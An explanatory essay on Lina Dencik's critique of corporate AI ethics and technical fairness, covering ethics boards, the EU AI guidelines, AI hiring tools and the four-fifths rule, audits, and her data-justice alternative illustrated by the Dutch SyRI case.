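# Lina Dencik's critique of AI ethics and technical fairness

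## Who is Lina Dencik, and why does she say AI ethics takes the politics out of data harms?

Lina Dencik is a professor at Goldsmiths, University of London, who studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect social justice. Governments and employers increasingly use data systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a benefit payment or permission to cross a border, and these systems can treat poorer people and minorities worse than others. The usual remedies are codes of ethics, review boards and technical corrections for bias. Dencik argues that these remedies, which she does not reject, tend to turn harms rooted in inequality and power into faults that experts can repair. In 2020, she and Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University argued that companies' ethics processes can take the politics out of a dispute. Drawing on a study of hiring software, she also argued that fairness work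 in computer science can neutralise challenges to discrimination.

Dencik came to the subject through research on government surveillance. In 2016 she co-founded Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, which she directed with Arne Hintz and Joanna Redden, according to the university's *Data Justice Lab launched*. From 2018 to 2023 the European Research Council (ERC) funded her project DATAJUSTICE, whose researchers studied asylum procedures, policing and workplaces in several European countries, according to the final report, CORDIS's *Data Justice*. She is now University Research Leader in AI Justice at Goldsmiths, according to her staff page, *Lina Dencik*. In 2025 the ERC awarded her a further €2.5 million to study technology firms and the European welfare state, a grant she discusses in Goldsmiths' *€2.5 million project examines use of AI and platform providers*. The project's working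 idea, according to the CORDIS summary, is the "tenant-state", a welfare state that depends on technology companies much as a tenant depends on a landlord.

Datafication, a term Dencik uses throughout her work, means turning social life into data that organisations collect, analyse and act on. For example, when a benefits office predicts fraud from claimants' records, a decision that once depended on an official's judgement now depends partly on a computer's forecast. AI ethics, earlier called data ethics, covers the principles, codes, review boards and research meant to guide the responsible use of such systems.

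A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. Suppose a hiring program selects 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women for interviews. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6. Debiasing means changing the program's data, inputs or training to improve its score on the metric, which here means bringing the ratio closer to 1. An engineer might remove an input that closely tracks sex, or retrain the program on a different set of past applicants.

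### Where the critique began

In June 2013 the first documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how much data the American and British intelligence agencies collected about ordinary communication. Much of the resistance that followed consisted of encryption tools and campaigns for stronger privacy law. Dencik and two Cardiff colleagues wanted to know whether activists with other causes had joined in. Between March and June 2015 they held 11 interviews of about an hour each with people from British groups, including Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Stop the War Coalition and the housing organisers ACORN.

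*Towards data justice* (2016), by Dencik, Hintz and Cable, reports that few of the activists were surprised by the leaks. Many had met police infiltrators in their own groups or knew someone who had. Yet at the time of the interviews, only Greenpeace had overhauled its communications as a direct result, and most of the others did not routinely use encryption. Some said they lacked the skills or the money. Others depended on Facebook to reach people, or felt that secrecy conflicted with being an open mass movement. Most also saw surveillance as an issue for others to deal with. "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance," said an anti-fracking activist. Dencik and her co-authors concluded that activists had "out-sourced" the issue to expert communities of technologists and digital-rights organisations.

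Eleven interviews, mostly arranged through existing contacts, are weak evidence for a claim about British activism. The researchers also deliberately left out groups that worked on digital rights, so their selection created part of the division they found. It is still striking that groups with good reason to fear the police treated mass data collection as a matter for specialists.

Dencik and her colleagues argued that this division of labour had harmful political effects. Some digital-rights campaigners who opposed mass surveillance had come to see "targeted" surveillance as a harmless alternative, although its typical targets are minorities and political activists. Technology companies that sold encryption could pose as the public's protectors while their own business depended on collecting data. Dencik and her colleagues proposed "data justice" as a name for an approach that would make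 data part of existing struggles over work, housing, discrimination or poverty. Dencik and others later developed the idea in a book.

As public debate moved from privacy to AI, Dencik saw much the same thing happening again. In the University of Helsinki's *INEQ Interview with Lina Dencik* (2020), she complained that people had treated questions of inequality as technical problems that better algorithms could fix, and that much of the remaining discussion concerned guidelines for handling data. *Data justice* (Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, 2022) attributes the boom in ethics partly to doubts about the scope and enforcement of the European Union's new data protection law, which data ethics promised to supplement.

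### What Taylor and Dencik studied

The fullest statement of the case against company ethics is Taylor and Dencik's ten-page article *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), in which they examined what firms use ethics to do. They drew on fieldwork from 2014 to 2019, including interviews and observation at mobile network operators and data consultancies, and on conferences and policy meetings in several European countries. They finished with a round of interviews specifically about company ethics. The number of these interviews is unclear. They report eight interviews in one place and nine interviewees in another, but list the roles of only seven people: three leaders of civil society organisations, two company employees who ran ethics programmes, one ethicist and one independent member of a corporate ethics committee.

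All the interviewees in this last round lived or worked in Europe, though the firms they discussed were largely American. Some other sources asked not to be named, so readers cannot check those findings. The two company employees, from Facebook and the data analytics firm Palantir, had good reason to present their programmes favourably, while the campaigners who criticised such programmes most sharply mostly saw them from outside. This material is good evidence of how people in and around the industry talk about ethics, but it cannot show how common a practice is across the industry or what a firm would have done without an ethics board.

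Taylor and Dencik describe data ethics as a network of overlapping nodes. One consists of academic philosophers, who ask which uses of data and algorithms are morally good. Another consists of applied ethicists, computer scientists and social scientists, many of whom work in or with companies on privacy, discrimination and transparency. A third is civil society, where organisations write guidelines for putting data to good use and UNI Global Union, a trade union federation, has called for a global convention on ethical AI. Industry dominates the last, which is made up of consultants, companies' internal reviews and the specialists who try to shape them. Funding links the nodes, because Microsoft, Google and Facebook pay for conferences, fellowships and research centres and so support many of the scholars who criticise them. Taylor and Dencik aim their argument at the industry node. They say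 that they do not write as ethicists and do not endorse any ethical view of data technology.

They also separate ethical questions by scale. Micro-ethics concerns how an individual should handle data at work. Most professional codes are based on it. The consultancy Accenture, for instance, took its "universal principles" from medical research ethics: do good, respect persons, be just. Such a code requires data scientists to warn their employer if they think it is acting wrongly, but places no comparable duty on the company. Macro-ethics concerns how society should govern a technology, what effects it will have across places and generations, and where it should not be used at all. The people who work on these larger questions, mostly academics, often do not call their work ethics.

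A person can meet the first standard while working for an organisation that fails the second. Cambridge Analytica and Global Science Research worked together to make Facebook users' data available for targeting American voters in 2016. People at each firm maintained that their own part of the work had respected research ethics, privacy and the law. Taylor and Dencik also describe a production line where an AI system measured how fast people worked, and those below the average lost their jobs. Under the interpretation they report, the measurements became personal data, which carries legal duties, only when they harmed the workers. An engineer whose code of ethics covered only personal data would have had no reason to stop before then.

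Writing a better code is harder than it sounds. Staff told to "be fair" may each understand something different by it, but if the firm lists forbidden harms precisely, they may feel free to do anything not on the list.

### From legitimacy to compliance

Depoliticising here means turning a dispute about power, purpose or who benefits into a matter of expertise or compliance. In Taylor and Dencik's account, criticism threatens a firm's reputation, its relations with its employees or its freedom from regulation, and the firm responds by opening an ethics process, such as an expert board or an internal review. Discussion then shifts "from the legitimacy of a particular intervention to privacy compliance". Employees and the public can see that someone is attending to their concerns, while the contract goes ahead.

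Palantir is their main example. Critics attacked it for taking core funding from the CIA, supporting the Trump administration's separation of migrant children from their parents, and supplying police technology out of public view. It had set up a board of privacy scholars in 2012 and had a privacy and civil liberties engineering team to advise staff. Courtney Bowman, a co-director of that team, told the authors in 2018 that Palantir hired many computer scientists from left-leaning universities who would not feel comfortable in a company with its public reputation. Bowman said the firm could now attract "candidates who otherwise would be unwilling to engage with us", and insisted that the effort was credible and not "privacy-washing". When asked whether the board or the team could stop a project, Bowman said they did not have what could be characterised as "an explicit veto".

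Palantir's published principles included privacy by design, human involvement in automated decisions and openness to oversight. Taylor and Dencik call these principles credible but object that none of them addresses the main charge against the company, which is that it should not be working for certain clients on certain projects at all. On policing, Palantir stressed its rigorous privacy policies, while the public argument was mostly about racial and economic inequality and about using probabilities to decide who loses their liberty. Hannah Couchman of the civil rights organisation Liberty described the same difficulty from a critic's position. Liberty hesitated to discuss how to make a technology safe when it objected to any use of that technology.

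The Palantir case supports the middle of the sequence better than its beginning or end. The board dates from 2012, years before the family separations, so it cannot have been a response to that scandal. The authors also don't identify a contract that Palantir would have lost without its ethics process. The link between ethics and recruitment should be treated with care too, because the authors added the words that connect the two in Bowman's quotation, in square brackets. And the process did not silence everyone. In 2019 a leading American privacy conference dropped Palantir as a sponsor after the conference's programme committee objected. The evidence for the shift of subject is stronger, because anyone can compare Palantir's principles with its critics' complaints.

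### The deleted red lines

The second example comes from public policy. In 2018 and 2019, a 52-member expert group wrote ethics guidelines on AI for the European Commission. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 members who represented companies or industry associations and four who were experts in ethics. One of these four was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition and AI systems that conceal what they are.

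Industry members then pressed for the term to be removed. The final text contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and instead described tensions between principles that developers should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC backed Metzinger's account, telling Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives had the term removed. She named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Taylor and Dencik saw the episode as an attempt by industry to capture the starting point of ethical reflection. Replacing a ban with a trade-off removes the question of whether anyone should build a system and leaves only the question of how to build it.

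Metzinger called this "ethics washing", which he defined on slides for a March 2019 hearing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (European Parliament, 2019). Taylor and Dencik apply the term where a firm's engagement with ethics diverts attention from actual violations of rights, but they allow that the same activity may be an early response to public pressure. They quote the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who expected that pressure to push company committees beyond compliance. They also cite the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, who defended ethics against a looser use of the term in a 2020 conference paper.

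Academics as well as industry pressed for deletions. Two academic members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave unless the group removed a section on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. In his slides, he asked for a European network of academic ethics that would receive an eighth of the planned investment.

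The guidelines did not permanently prevent binding law either, since the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Industry has had more success in delaying it. After businesses complained of overlapping rules, EU governments and lawmakers tentatively agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Businesses lobbied openly about costs and did not need an ethics debate to get that delay.

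### A board that asked about the business

Taylor and Dencik include a company's review panel that does not fit their pattern. DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought, set up a health division in 2016 and invited outsiders to scrutinise its work with the National Health Service. The reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements and could commission their own experts at DeepMind's expense. According to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'*, the Information Commissioner's Office found that DeepMind's early partnership with a London hospital trust, which transferred 1.6 million patients' records, had broken data protection law.

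In its second annual report, the company-funded DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) publicly raised macro-ethical questions that went well beyond compliance. It asked where the division's profit would come from, whether hospitals might be locked in to its products, and whether Google's parent company, Alphabet, could one day overrule the promises DeepMind had made. It urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet so that those promises would survive a change of management.

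Later in 2018 DeepMind announced that the division would move into Google, and the panel ended soon after the move. Taylor and Dencik call the panel "possibly a victim of its own success". Techzine, relaying The Wall Street Journal, cites disputes over the panel's access to information, the force of its recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. So a company can build an ethics process that keeps the politics in, but these reviewers had no power over the owner, a weakness they had identified themselves a few months earlier.

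Other companies have since cut back too. Fortune (2023) reported in the spring that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all shrunk their responsible-AI teams amid wider layoffs. Microsoft dismissed its whole ethics and society team, whose job was to connect the company's AI principles to product design, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules and principles. The cuts support the worry that ethics was an add-on to the business. They also suggest that firms did not value it highly as protection, since they gave up some of it when money was short.

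### A broader ethics

Taylor and Dencik object to ethics without politics, which they compare to "selecting new wallpaper for a building that is on fire". They do not conclude that companies or governments should abandon ethics. They report the view of Silkie Carlo, then director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that new law on AI would need an ethical background, and they point to Germany's data ethics commission, whose task was to propose legislation. They argue that real ethical reflection takes place before anyone acts, among people who are still free to choose. When the business model has already determined the course of action, an ethics board can only justify it and limit the damage.

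Taylor and Dencik would therefore start with groups as well as individuals, and include the communities that a system affects in discussions of which uses of data are acceptable. They would have regulators enforce trustworthy conduct, whereas companies now try to inspire trust. They use self-driving cars as an example. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should hit if it could not avoid everyone. Taylor and Dencik think this question takes the cars for granted, and they would first ask whether people want a world of cars at all.

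## What happens when discrimination is treated as bias to be removed?

Employers can now buy software marketed as making hiring fairer as well as faster. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, examined three such products used in the UK: Pymetrics and HireVue, both American, and Applied, which is British. They chose companies that claimed to tackle discrimination and had published enough about their methods for outsiders to analyse.

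The three researchers worked from patents, white papers, marketing material, recorded seminars and, for Pymetrics, some open-source auditing code. They had no access to the trained models or the employers' data, and they did not test whether the tools pick good workers. Their study therefore shows how vendors understand bias but not whether any applicant suffered from it. The researchers do not suggest that people choose more fairly than machines, and they note that discrimination against ethnic minorities in British hiring has changed little since the 1960s.

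### How the three tools handle bias

Applicants assessed by Pymetrics play computer games based on neuroscience research. The software scores their play for traits such as learning and delayed gratification. It then compares these scores with those of employees the employer considers top performers in the same role, and gives a higher "fit" score for a closer match. To look for bias, Pymetrics compares scores across age groups, sexes and ethnic groups. According to its patent, some games produced different scores by age or sex, but the final fit score showed no statistically significant difference by age, sex or race.

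HireVue scores applicants on games and recorded video interviews, assessing both what they say and how they speak. If the results favour one group too strongly, the company removes the measurements responsible, retrains the model and tests it again. In the company's own example, the best technical-support staff might tend to speak slowly, but if men do so more often than women, the model should ignore speaking speed.

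A HireVue patent describes a second method, which changes the training itself. A model learns by reducing a number that represents its total error, and a large group usually dominates that total because it has more members. The patent replaces the total with this sum:

total = error for group A + error for group B + error for group C + penalty

The method scales each group's error so that the group's size does not matter. Suppose group A has 900 people with an average error of 1, and group B has 100 people with an average error of 4. In an ordinary sum, B accounts for 400 of 1,300 points, or 31%. If each group's average counts equally, B accounts for 4 of 5 points, or 80%, so improving the predictions for B matters much more. The user also chooses a penalty, which applies only if the model's selections break the four-fifths rule. In the patent's example, the penalty is the same for a ratio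 of 0.79 as for a ratio of 0.30.

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues found no test results for this proposal. They also warn that adding many penalties weakens the influence of each one and can stop training from settling on a useful model.

Applied's hiring software leaves the judging to people. It flags gendered wording in job advertisements and hides applicants' identities. It also splits applications into separate answers, which Applied advises employers to shuffle and give to several scorers. Charts then show the employer where in the process each group of applicants drops out.

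### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that American regulators issued in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate and flags a selection procedure if any ratio is below 0.8. Suppose three groups of 500 people apply, and the employer selects 350, 320 and 330 of them. The selection rates are 70%, 64% and 66%. The lowest ratio is 64/70, or 0.91, so the procedure passes. The rule would flag it only if the employer selected fewer than 280 people from one of the lower groups. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues use the same figures but divide the raw counts, which gives the same ratios only if the groups are equal in size.

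Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Kim, a law professor, argue in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule* that tests like the four-fifths rule have important limits even as a check on past decisions. The rule is also easy to build into software, so developers can train a model to pass it, as they would with HireVue's penalty. This adds the danger that they will game the test.

A tool can also pass separate checks by sex and race while treating combinations of the two very differently. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

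| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White women | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Black men | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Black women | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The employer selects 120 of 200 men and 120 of 200 women, and also 120 of 200 white applicants and 120 of 200 Black applicants, so the ratios by sex and by race are both 1.0. But Black women and white men are each selected at only 0.71 of the rate for white women and Black men. Pymetrics compared groups on one attribute at a time, so its published tests would not reveal a pattern like this.

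### Which objections could a better metric meet?

A metric that compares subgroups directly could in principle address the objection about combined groups. But the subgroups may be small, and a model that has to satisfy many conditions at once is harder to train.

The vendors' examples and published tests also leave out social class and disability. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues point out that an applicant's language can reveal their social class and affect their chance of an interview. Employers could extend the metric to class if they collected the data and agreed on the categories. Disability would be harder to include because disabilities differ so much that an average for all disabled applicants could hide the fact that a particular game excludes some of them.

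An employer also cannot see how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it cannot count the good workers whom the software wrongly screened out or check whether this happened more often in one group. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has proposed comparing error rates instead of selection rates. That metric already exists, but the employer would need new evidence to use it, for instance by hiring some low-scoring applicants and seeing how they did.

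The use of "top performers" as a model is a harder problem, because if managers have always given the best ratings to people like themselves, the software will learn to select similar people. Developers can use a fairness metric to even out selection rates, but not to decide what good work is. Biased judgements in the data can also make the metric misleading. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, describes work by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination. Their models looked unbiased by the usual metrics, but a gap of 10 percentage points remained after the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

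The objection about exporting American law concerns employers' justifications as well as numerical thresholds. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits rules that apply to everyone but put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and it sets no fixed ratio. A tribunal may compare the proportions of each group that lose out, but whether the difference matters depends on the context. The employer can then defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, though saving money is not enough on its own. A vendor could replace the 0.8 threshold with another, but someone would still have to judge whether the employer's reasons are good enough. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could code that judgement into a hiring tool.

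No metric would change the employer's power over the applicant. The software gives employers detailed information about applicants, who cannot negotiate over its use and may never learn why they failed. Unions, regulators and courts can sometimes spot and challenge biased hiring by people, but they may miss bias inside a closed system. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues therefore warn of "neutralising challenges in a way that actively facilitates discrimination and inequality". Taylor and Dencik's charge against company ethics is different. Palantir's principles did not address its critics' main complaint, whereas hiring vendors respond to a narrower version of the complaint about discrimination.

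The warning describes a risk, and the study identifies no worker or union whose challenge failed because a vendor had advertised its software as fair. The study also acknowledges that asking vendors to deal with power in the labour market might seem unreasonable.

### A legal route that Britain has narrowed

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues thought data protection law might help European applicants more than equality law, because applicants could use it without proving bias. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applied in the UK, restricted important decisions made by software alone. An employer could ask for explicit consent, but European data protection authorities doubted that people can freely refuse an employer. The researchers concluded that fully automated hiring was plausibly illegal in the EU, but that employers might get round the restriction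 by having a manager rubber-stamp the software's choice, or by arguing that thousands of applications made automation necessary.

Britain has since replaced Article 22 with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the remaining restriction on employers covers only important decisions that use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity. The argument that fully automated hiring is probably unlawful is therefore much weaker in Britain, though it still applies in the EU. The objections based on the Equality Act do not depend on that argument.

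### What the Pymetrics auditors could check

In the summer of 2020, Pymetrics gave researchers from Northeastern University the access that the earlier study had lacked. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that they received the company's source code, internal manuals and eight of the files its data scientists use to build models. Six of the files came from recent projects for employers, and another came with its full data.

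Pymetrics paid $104,465 for the audit under a contract with Northeastern University, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. To protect their independence, the auditors published the contract, kept their tests secret from the company and collected the money before they delivered their findings. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, but it could not veto what they wrote.

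Pymetrics typically trains a model to distinguish 50 to 100 of an employer's high performers from a sample of other players, then tests it on more than 10,000 people who have given their sex and ethnicity. The auditors confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and that the models did not use these characteristics as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data, but could not. A dishonest employer might, for example, have one person play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 employees.

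Pymetrics was weaker at guarding against human error. Its software didn't prevent a data scientist from releasing an untested model, so the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors judged reasonable. They also found that some groups had more missing game data than others. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median score for all players, which could have misrepresented those groups, but other ways of filling them made little difference to the result. Wilson and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit, within the limits they had set out.

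Pymetrics's auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games measure ability or predict performance at work, and they offered no view on the ethics of choosing workers this way. Their remit also excluded compliance with the GDPR. The audit is strong evidence that the standard product did what Pymetrics claimed in 2020, but it leaves most of the earlier study's objections unanswered.

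Pymetrics was interested in checking combinations of race and sex, but US regulations did not require this, and choosing a less accurate model for that purpose might have exposed the company to a legal dispute. The obstacle was American law more than mathematics. When Pymetrics cannot find a model that is both accurate and compliant, its staff may go back to the employer and reconsider who counts as a high performer. A failed fairness test can therefore lead to a new discussion of what counts as merit, although applicants have no part in it.

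New York City now requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) describes Pymetrics models that still start from an employer's top performers. *Auditing the Audits*, a study of reports published under the law, found that many tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule once missing demographic data is taken into account. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) object more broadly that technical audits often fail to examine the assumptions behind hiring tools.

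Some engineers have responded with more auditing. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) cites the study by Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards among several works on hiring, then presents its software as the missing way to audit and explain each decision. The software could help a rejected applicant, but it does not change the employer's definition of a good worker.

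### Who decides what is fair?

Two years after the hiring study, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero extended the argument to "fairness by design", the practice of building fairness into a system from the start. They compare it to "privacy by design", where engineers started from the same abstract idea and built very different systems. There is even less agreement about fairness. They report that other scholars have questioned whether technologists can legitimately be the "arbiters of justice claims". They themselves argue that fairness should cover more than what a computer can measure, and that the technology industry should not dictate which problems count or how to solve them.

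Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero add that computational definitions of fairness tend to assume a system that covers everyone, while many real systems target particular groups. For example, a council might use fraud-detection software only in its poorest district. The software could make equally few mistakes about men and women there, yet residents of richer districts would face no scrutiny. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero see bias as a structural feature of data systems rather than a bug, because these systems continue a long history of sorting and excluding people. They still see a use for technical work, including tools that protect communities from systems designed around an institution's interests.

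The Pymetrics case only partly fits the picture of technologists as judges. Regulators wrote the four-fifths rule and defined the groups, and employers chose the top performers. The engineers had real influence because they decided how to turn these choices into a working system, but employers and regulators held much of the power.

*Data justice in the "twin objective" of market and risk* (Niklas and Dencik, 2024) examines how the EU makes such choices, drawing on policy documents and public consultations from 2017 to 2023. Niklas and Dencik found that discrimination had moved from the margins of the debate about AI to the mainstream, but that policymakers treated it as an inevitable risk tied to a system's technical features and the context of its use. Policymakers proposed procedural safeguards, supported by a market for trustworthy AI. Niklas and Dencik accept that this approach answers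 some of the criticism, but argue that it may also "contain and neutralize such critique in the interest of marketization".

*'Rescuing' data justice?* (Dencik, 2025) argues that if policymakers trace discrimination to faulty data or opaque software, the natural remedies are impact assessments, more data and debiasing. These measures reduce friction and help investment continue, while questions about racism or poverty receive less attention. Policy documents are good evidence of how officials define a problem, but they cannot show that a different definition would have led to stronger protection.

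The AI Act, which classes most hiring software as high-risk, resembles product regulation. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, explains that companies will mostly assess their own systems, and calls this weaker than an outside assessment. But the guide also tells equality bodies how to obtain companies' documents and raise concerns with national authorities, so the Act may give opponents of discrimination some new tools.

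*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the postponement EU lawmakers had tentatively agreed is now law, so the Act's main duties for hiring software start on 2 December 2027. The requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight remain the same. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that EU lawmakers have merely bought time.

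In her 2025 article, Dencik also mentions the recent "existentialist" turn in public debate about AI. She reports that some people think this turn helps the industry by drawing attention to possible future scenarios and away from present harm and power. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

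## What does Dencik want instead, and what has it achieved?

Dencik's alternative is data justice, which means judging data systems by their part in social inequality and power, not only by privacy or accuracy. The fullest account is *Data Justice* (2022), a book she wrote with Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré, her fellow directors of the Data Justice Lab. The four divided its eight chapters among themselves. According to Dafne Calvo's (2023) review in *Revista de Comunicación*, Dencik argues in the opening chapter that technology companies exploit monopolies to accumulate data and profit from it. Redden writes about government and the harms that data systems cause, Treré about Western assumptions and social movements, and Hintz about policy and citizenship. Hintz complains that citizens have become consumers, with many digital services to choose from but little say in their design.

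In the closing chapter, "Data and Social Justice", Dencik argues that data justice also concerns the reasons people give for datafication. A fraud-detection system, for example, rests on the belief that welfare fraud is a pressing problem and that prediction is a sensible response. An opponent could accept that the software is accurate and still reject that belief. According to Calvo, Dencik concludes that campaigns about technology need not demand more advanced technology, and that people's experiences will differ between countries. She offers data justice as a starting point for mobilisation.

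The four directors had been warier of the term "data justice" in 2019. In *Introduction to the special issue on Data Justice*, Dencik, Hintz and colleagues wrote that it could sound like an oxymoron, because data is so central to present-day capitalism, and that making it a goal might even help legitimise unjust structures. They preferred to use it as a form of critique, though they acknowledged that others treat it as an ideal to guide reform.

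### Fraser's three questions

Dencik takes much of her framework from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who separates three questions about justice: what it concerns, who is owed it, and how people should settle disputes about it. Fraser calls justice "abnormal" when people lack shared answers to these questions. Writing for DATAJUSTICE in 2018, Dencik, Fieke Jansen and Philippa Metcalfe argued that datafication makes all three harder to answer. People disagree about whether data is a resource that anyone can own. Data crosses borders, so it is unclear which public should have a say over its use. It is also unclear whether disputes should be settled by a court, a government or a mathematical definition of fairness.

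The Dutch government's use of System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for benefit and tax fraud illustrates these questions. According to the Asser Institute (2020), SyRI applied risk models to a wide variety of public databases and produced "risk alerts". Someone who starts with the technology will ask whether it uses personal data lawfully and flags the right people. On this view, justice is owed to each person whose records the government processes, and data protection officials or auditors can decide whether the system is acceptable. The likely remedies are better data, fewer errors and a way to appeal.

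Dencik and her co-authors would start with the people affected. Nazir reports in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* that the government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods. On this view, justice concerns the residents' incomes, their treatment as suspects and their lack of influence over welfare policy. These match Fraser's three kinds of injustice: unfair distribution, misrecognition and misrepresentation. The residents are owed justice as a group, including those the software never flags, and they should help decide whether the government uses such a system at all. Possible remedies then include simpler benefit rules or more tax inspections in rich districts, neither of which requires better software.

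### The argument for collectivity

In her 2025 article on "rescuing" data justice, Dencik tries to say what should replace the usual approach. She first argues that the main European responses to datafication treat injustice as harm to individuals and look for remedies in the market. The GDPR gives rights to each "data subject". Proposed data trusts would add an independent intermediary between that person and whoever collects the data. Research has found that European campaign groups often give privacy and free expression priority over racism and poverty. Dencik still considers rights useful, especially where employment law is weak or poorly enforced.

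She then turns to the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who criticized John Rawls's liberal theory of justice. Rawls applied his principles to a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. Cohen replied that justice also depends on how people treat one another in everyday life. In his best-known example, talented people who will work hard only for much higher pay fall short of justice, even if they obey every law. Dencik takes from Cohen the idea that justice applies to social relations generally, so fair procedures in public institutions are not enough.

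Dencik draws on Marxism and feminism to develop the idea. She takes critique from Marxism, above all of exploitation, where one group is in a position to take unfair advantage of another. In a datafied society, the two groups may be those with the means to collect and use data and those whom the data describes. Many Marxists also distrust rights because rights seem to assume separate, competing individuals, although some socialists accept rights based on human needs. She takes empowerment from feminism. Iris Marion Young argued that a theory of justice should look beyond the distribution of goods to the social structures that shape people's choices. Dencik adds that people who suffer an injustice should help define both the problem and the solution, which may turn out not to be about data.

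Dencik concludes in favour of collectivity, which means treating datafication as something that groups experience and should govern together. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen provides the most useful support for this view. Organisations use data about some people to draw conclusions about others who resemble them. If enough benefit claimants agree to share their bank records, for instance, software can learn patterns from them and apply these to claimants who refused. Individual consent cannot settle whether this is acceptable, so Viljoen proposes democratic institutions that would weigh the effects on the whole population.

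Cohen's work is an odd fit for Dencik's argument. His example concerns personal choices, and the same book argues that the most basic principles of justice do not depend on facts about society. Dencik distrusts ideal principles and starts from injustices that people actually experience. Viljoen's argument supports her case for collective decisions more directly.

### Which systems, and whose voice?

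A council that accepted all of Dencik's argument would still not know which systems to permit. The Dutch parliament, an elected collective body, approved SyRI. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes nearly a decade of pilot projects without a specific legal basis, followed by a law that parliament passed in 2014 without meaningful debate. Several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it.

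Dencik could reply that this was a poor example of collective decision-making, since the people under suspicion had little say. But if the government had consulted them, they might have opposed SyRI while most other voters supported it, and somebody would have had to decide how much weight each group's view deserved. Dencik follows Viljoen in recognising that democratic governance must balance competing interests, but she proposes no rule for doing so.

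Fraser offers part of an answer with "participatory parity", the idea that social arrangements should let everyone take part as equals. That principle counts against a system that singles out poor districts, and in favour of software that lets a disabled person do a job that was previously closed to them. It gives less guidance on a program that speeds up payments for most claimants but wrongly delays a few.

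Trade unions are Dencik's most developed example of organised collective power, but they may also struggle to represent the workers whom software manages most closely. *AI Inequalities at Work* (Dencik, Brand and colleagues, 2025) cites official figures showing that only 3.7% of union members are aged 16 to 24. Young people are overrepresented in warehouses and platform work, where software often allocates tasks and measures performance.

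Members of the Lab might say this is the wrong test. Redden (2025) writes that they do not understand data justice as having a predefined end goal or universal applications. That openness suits a research programme, but an official who has to approve or reject a contract needs a way to decide.

### The case against SyRI

Opponents of SyRI took the Dutch state to court and won. The Hague District Court's *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020) lists five organisations and two individuals as claimants. The organisations included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the campaign group Privacy First and the National Clients' Council, which represents people who rely on social security. The trade union confederation FNV joined them. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, submitted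 a brief that warned of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

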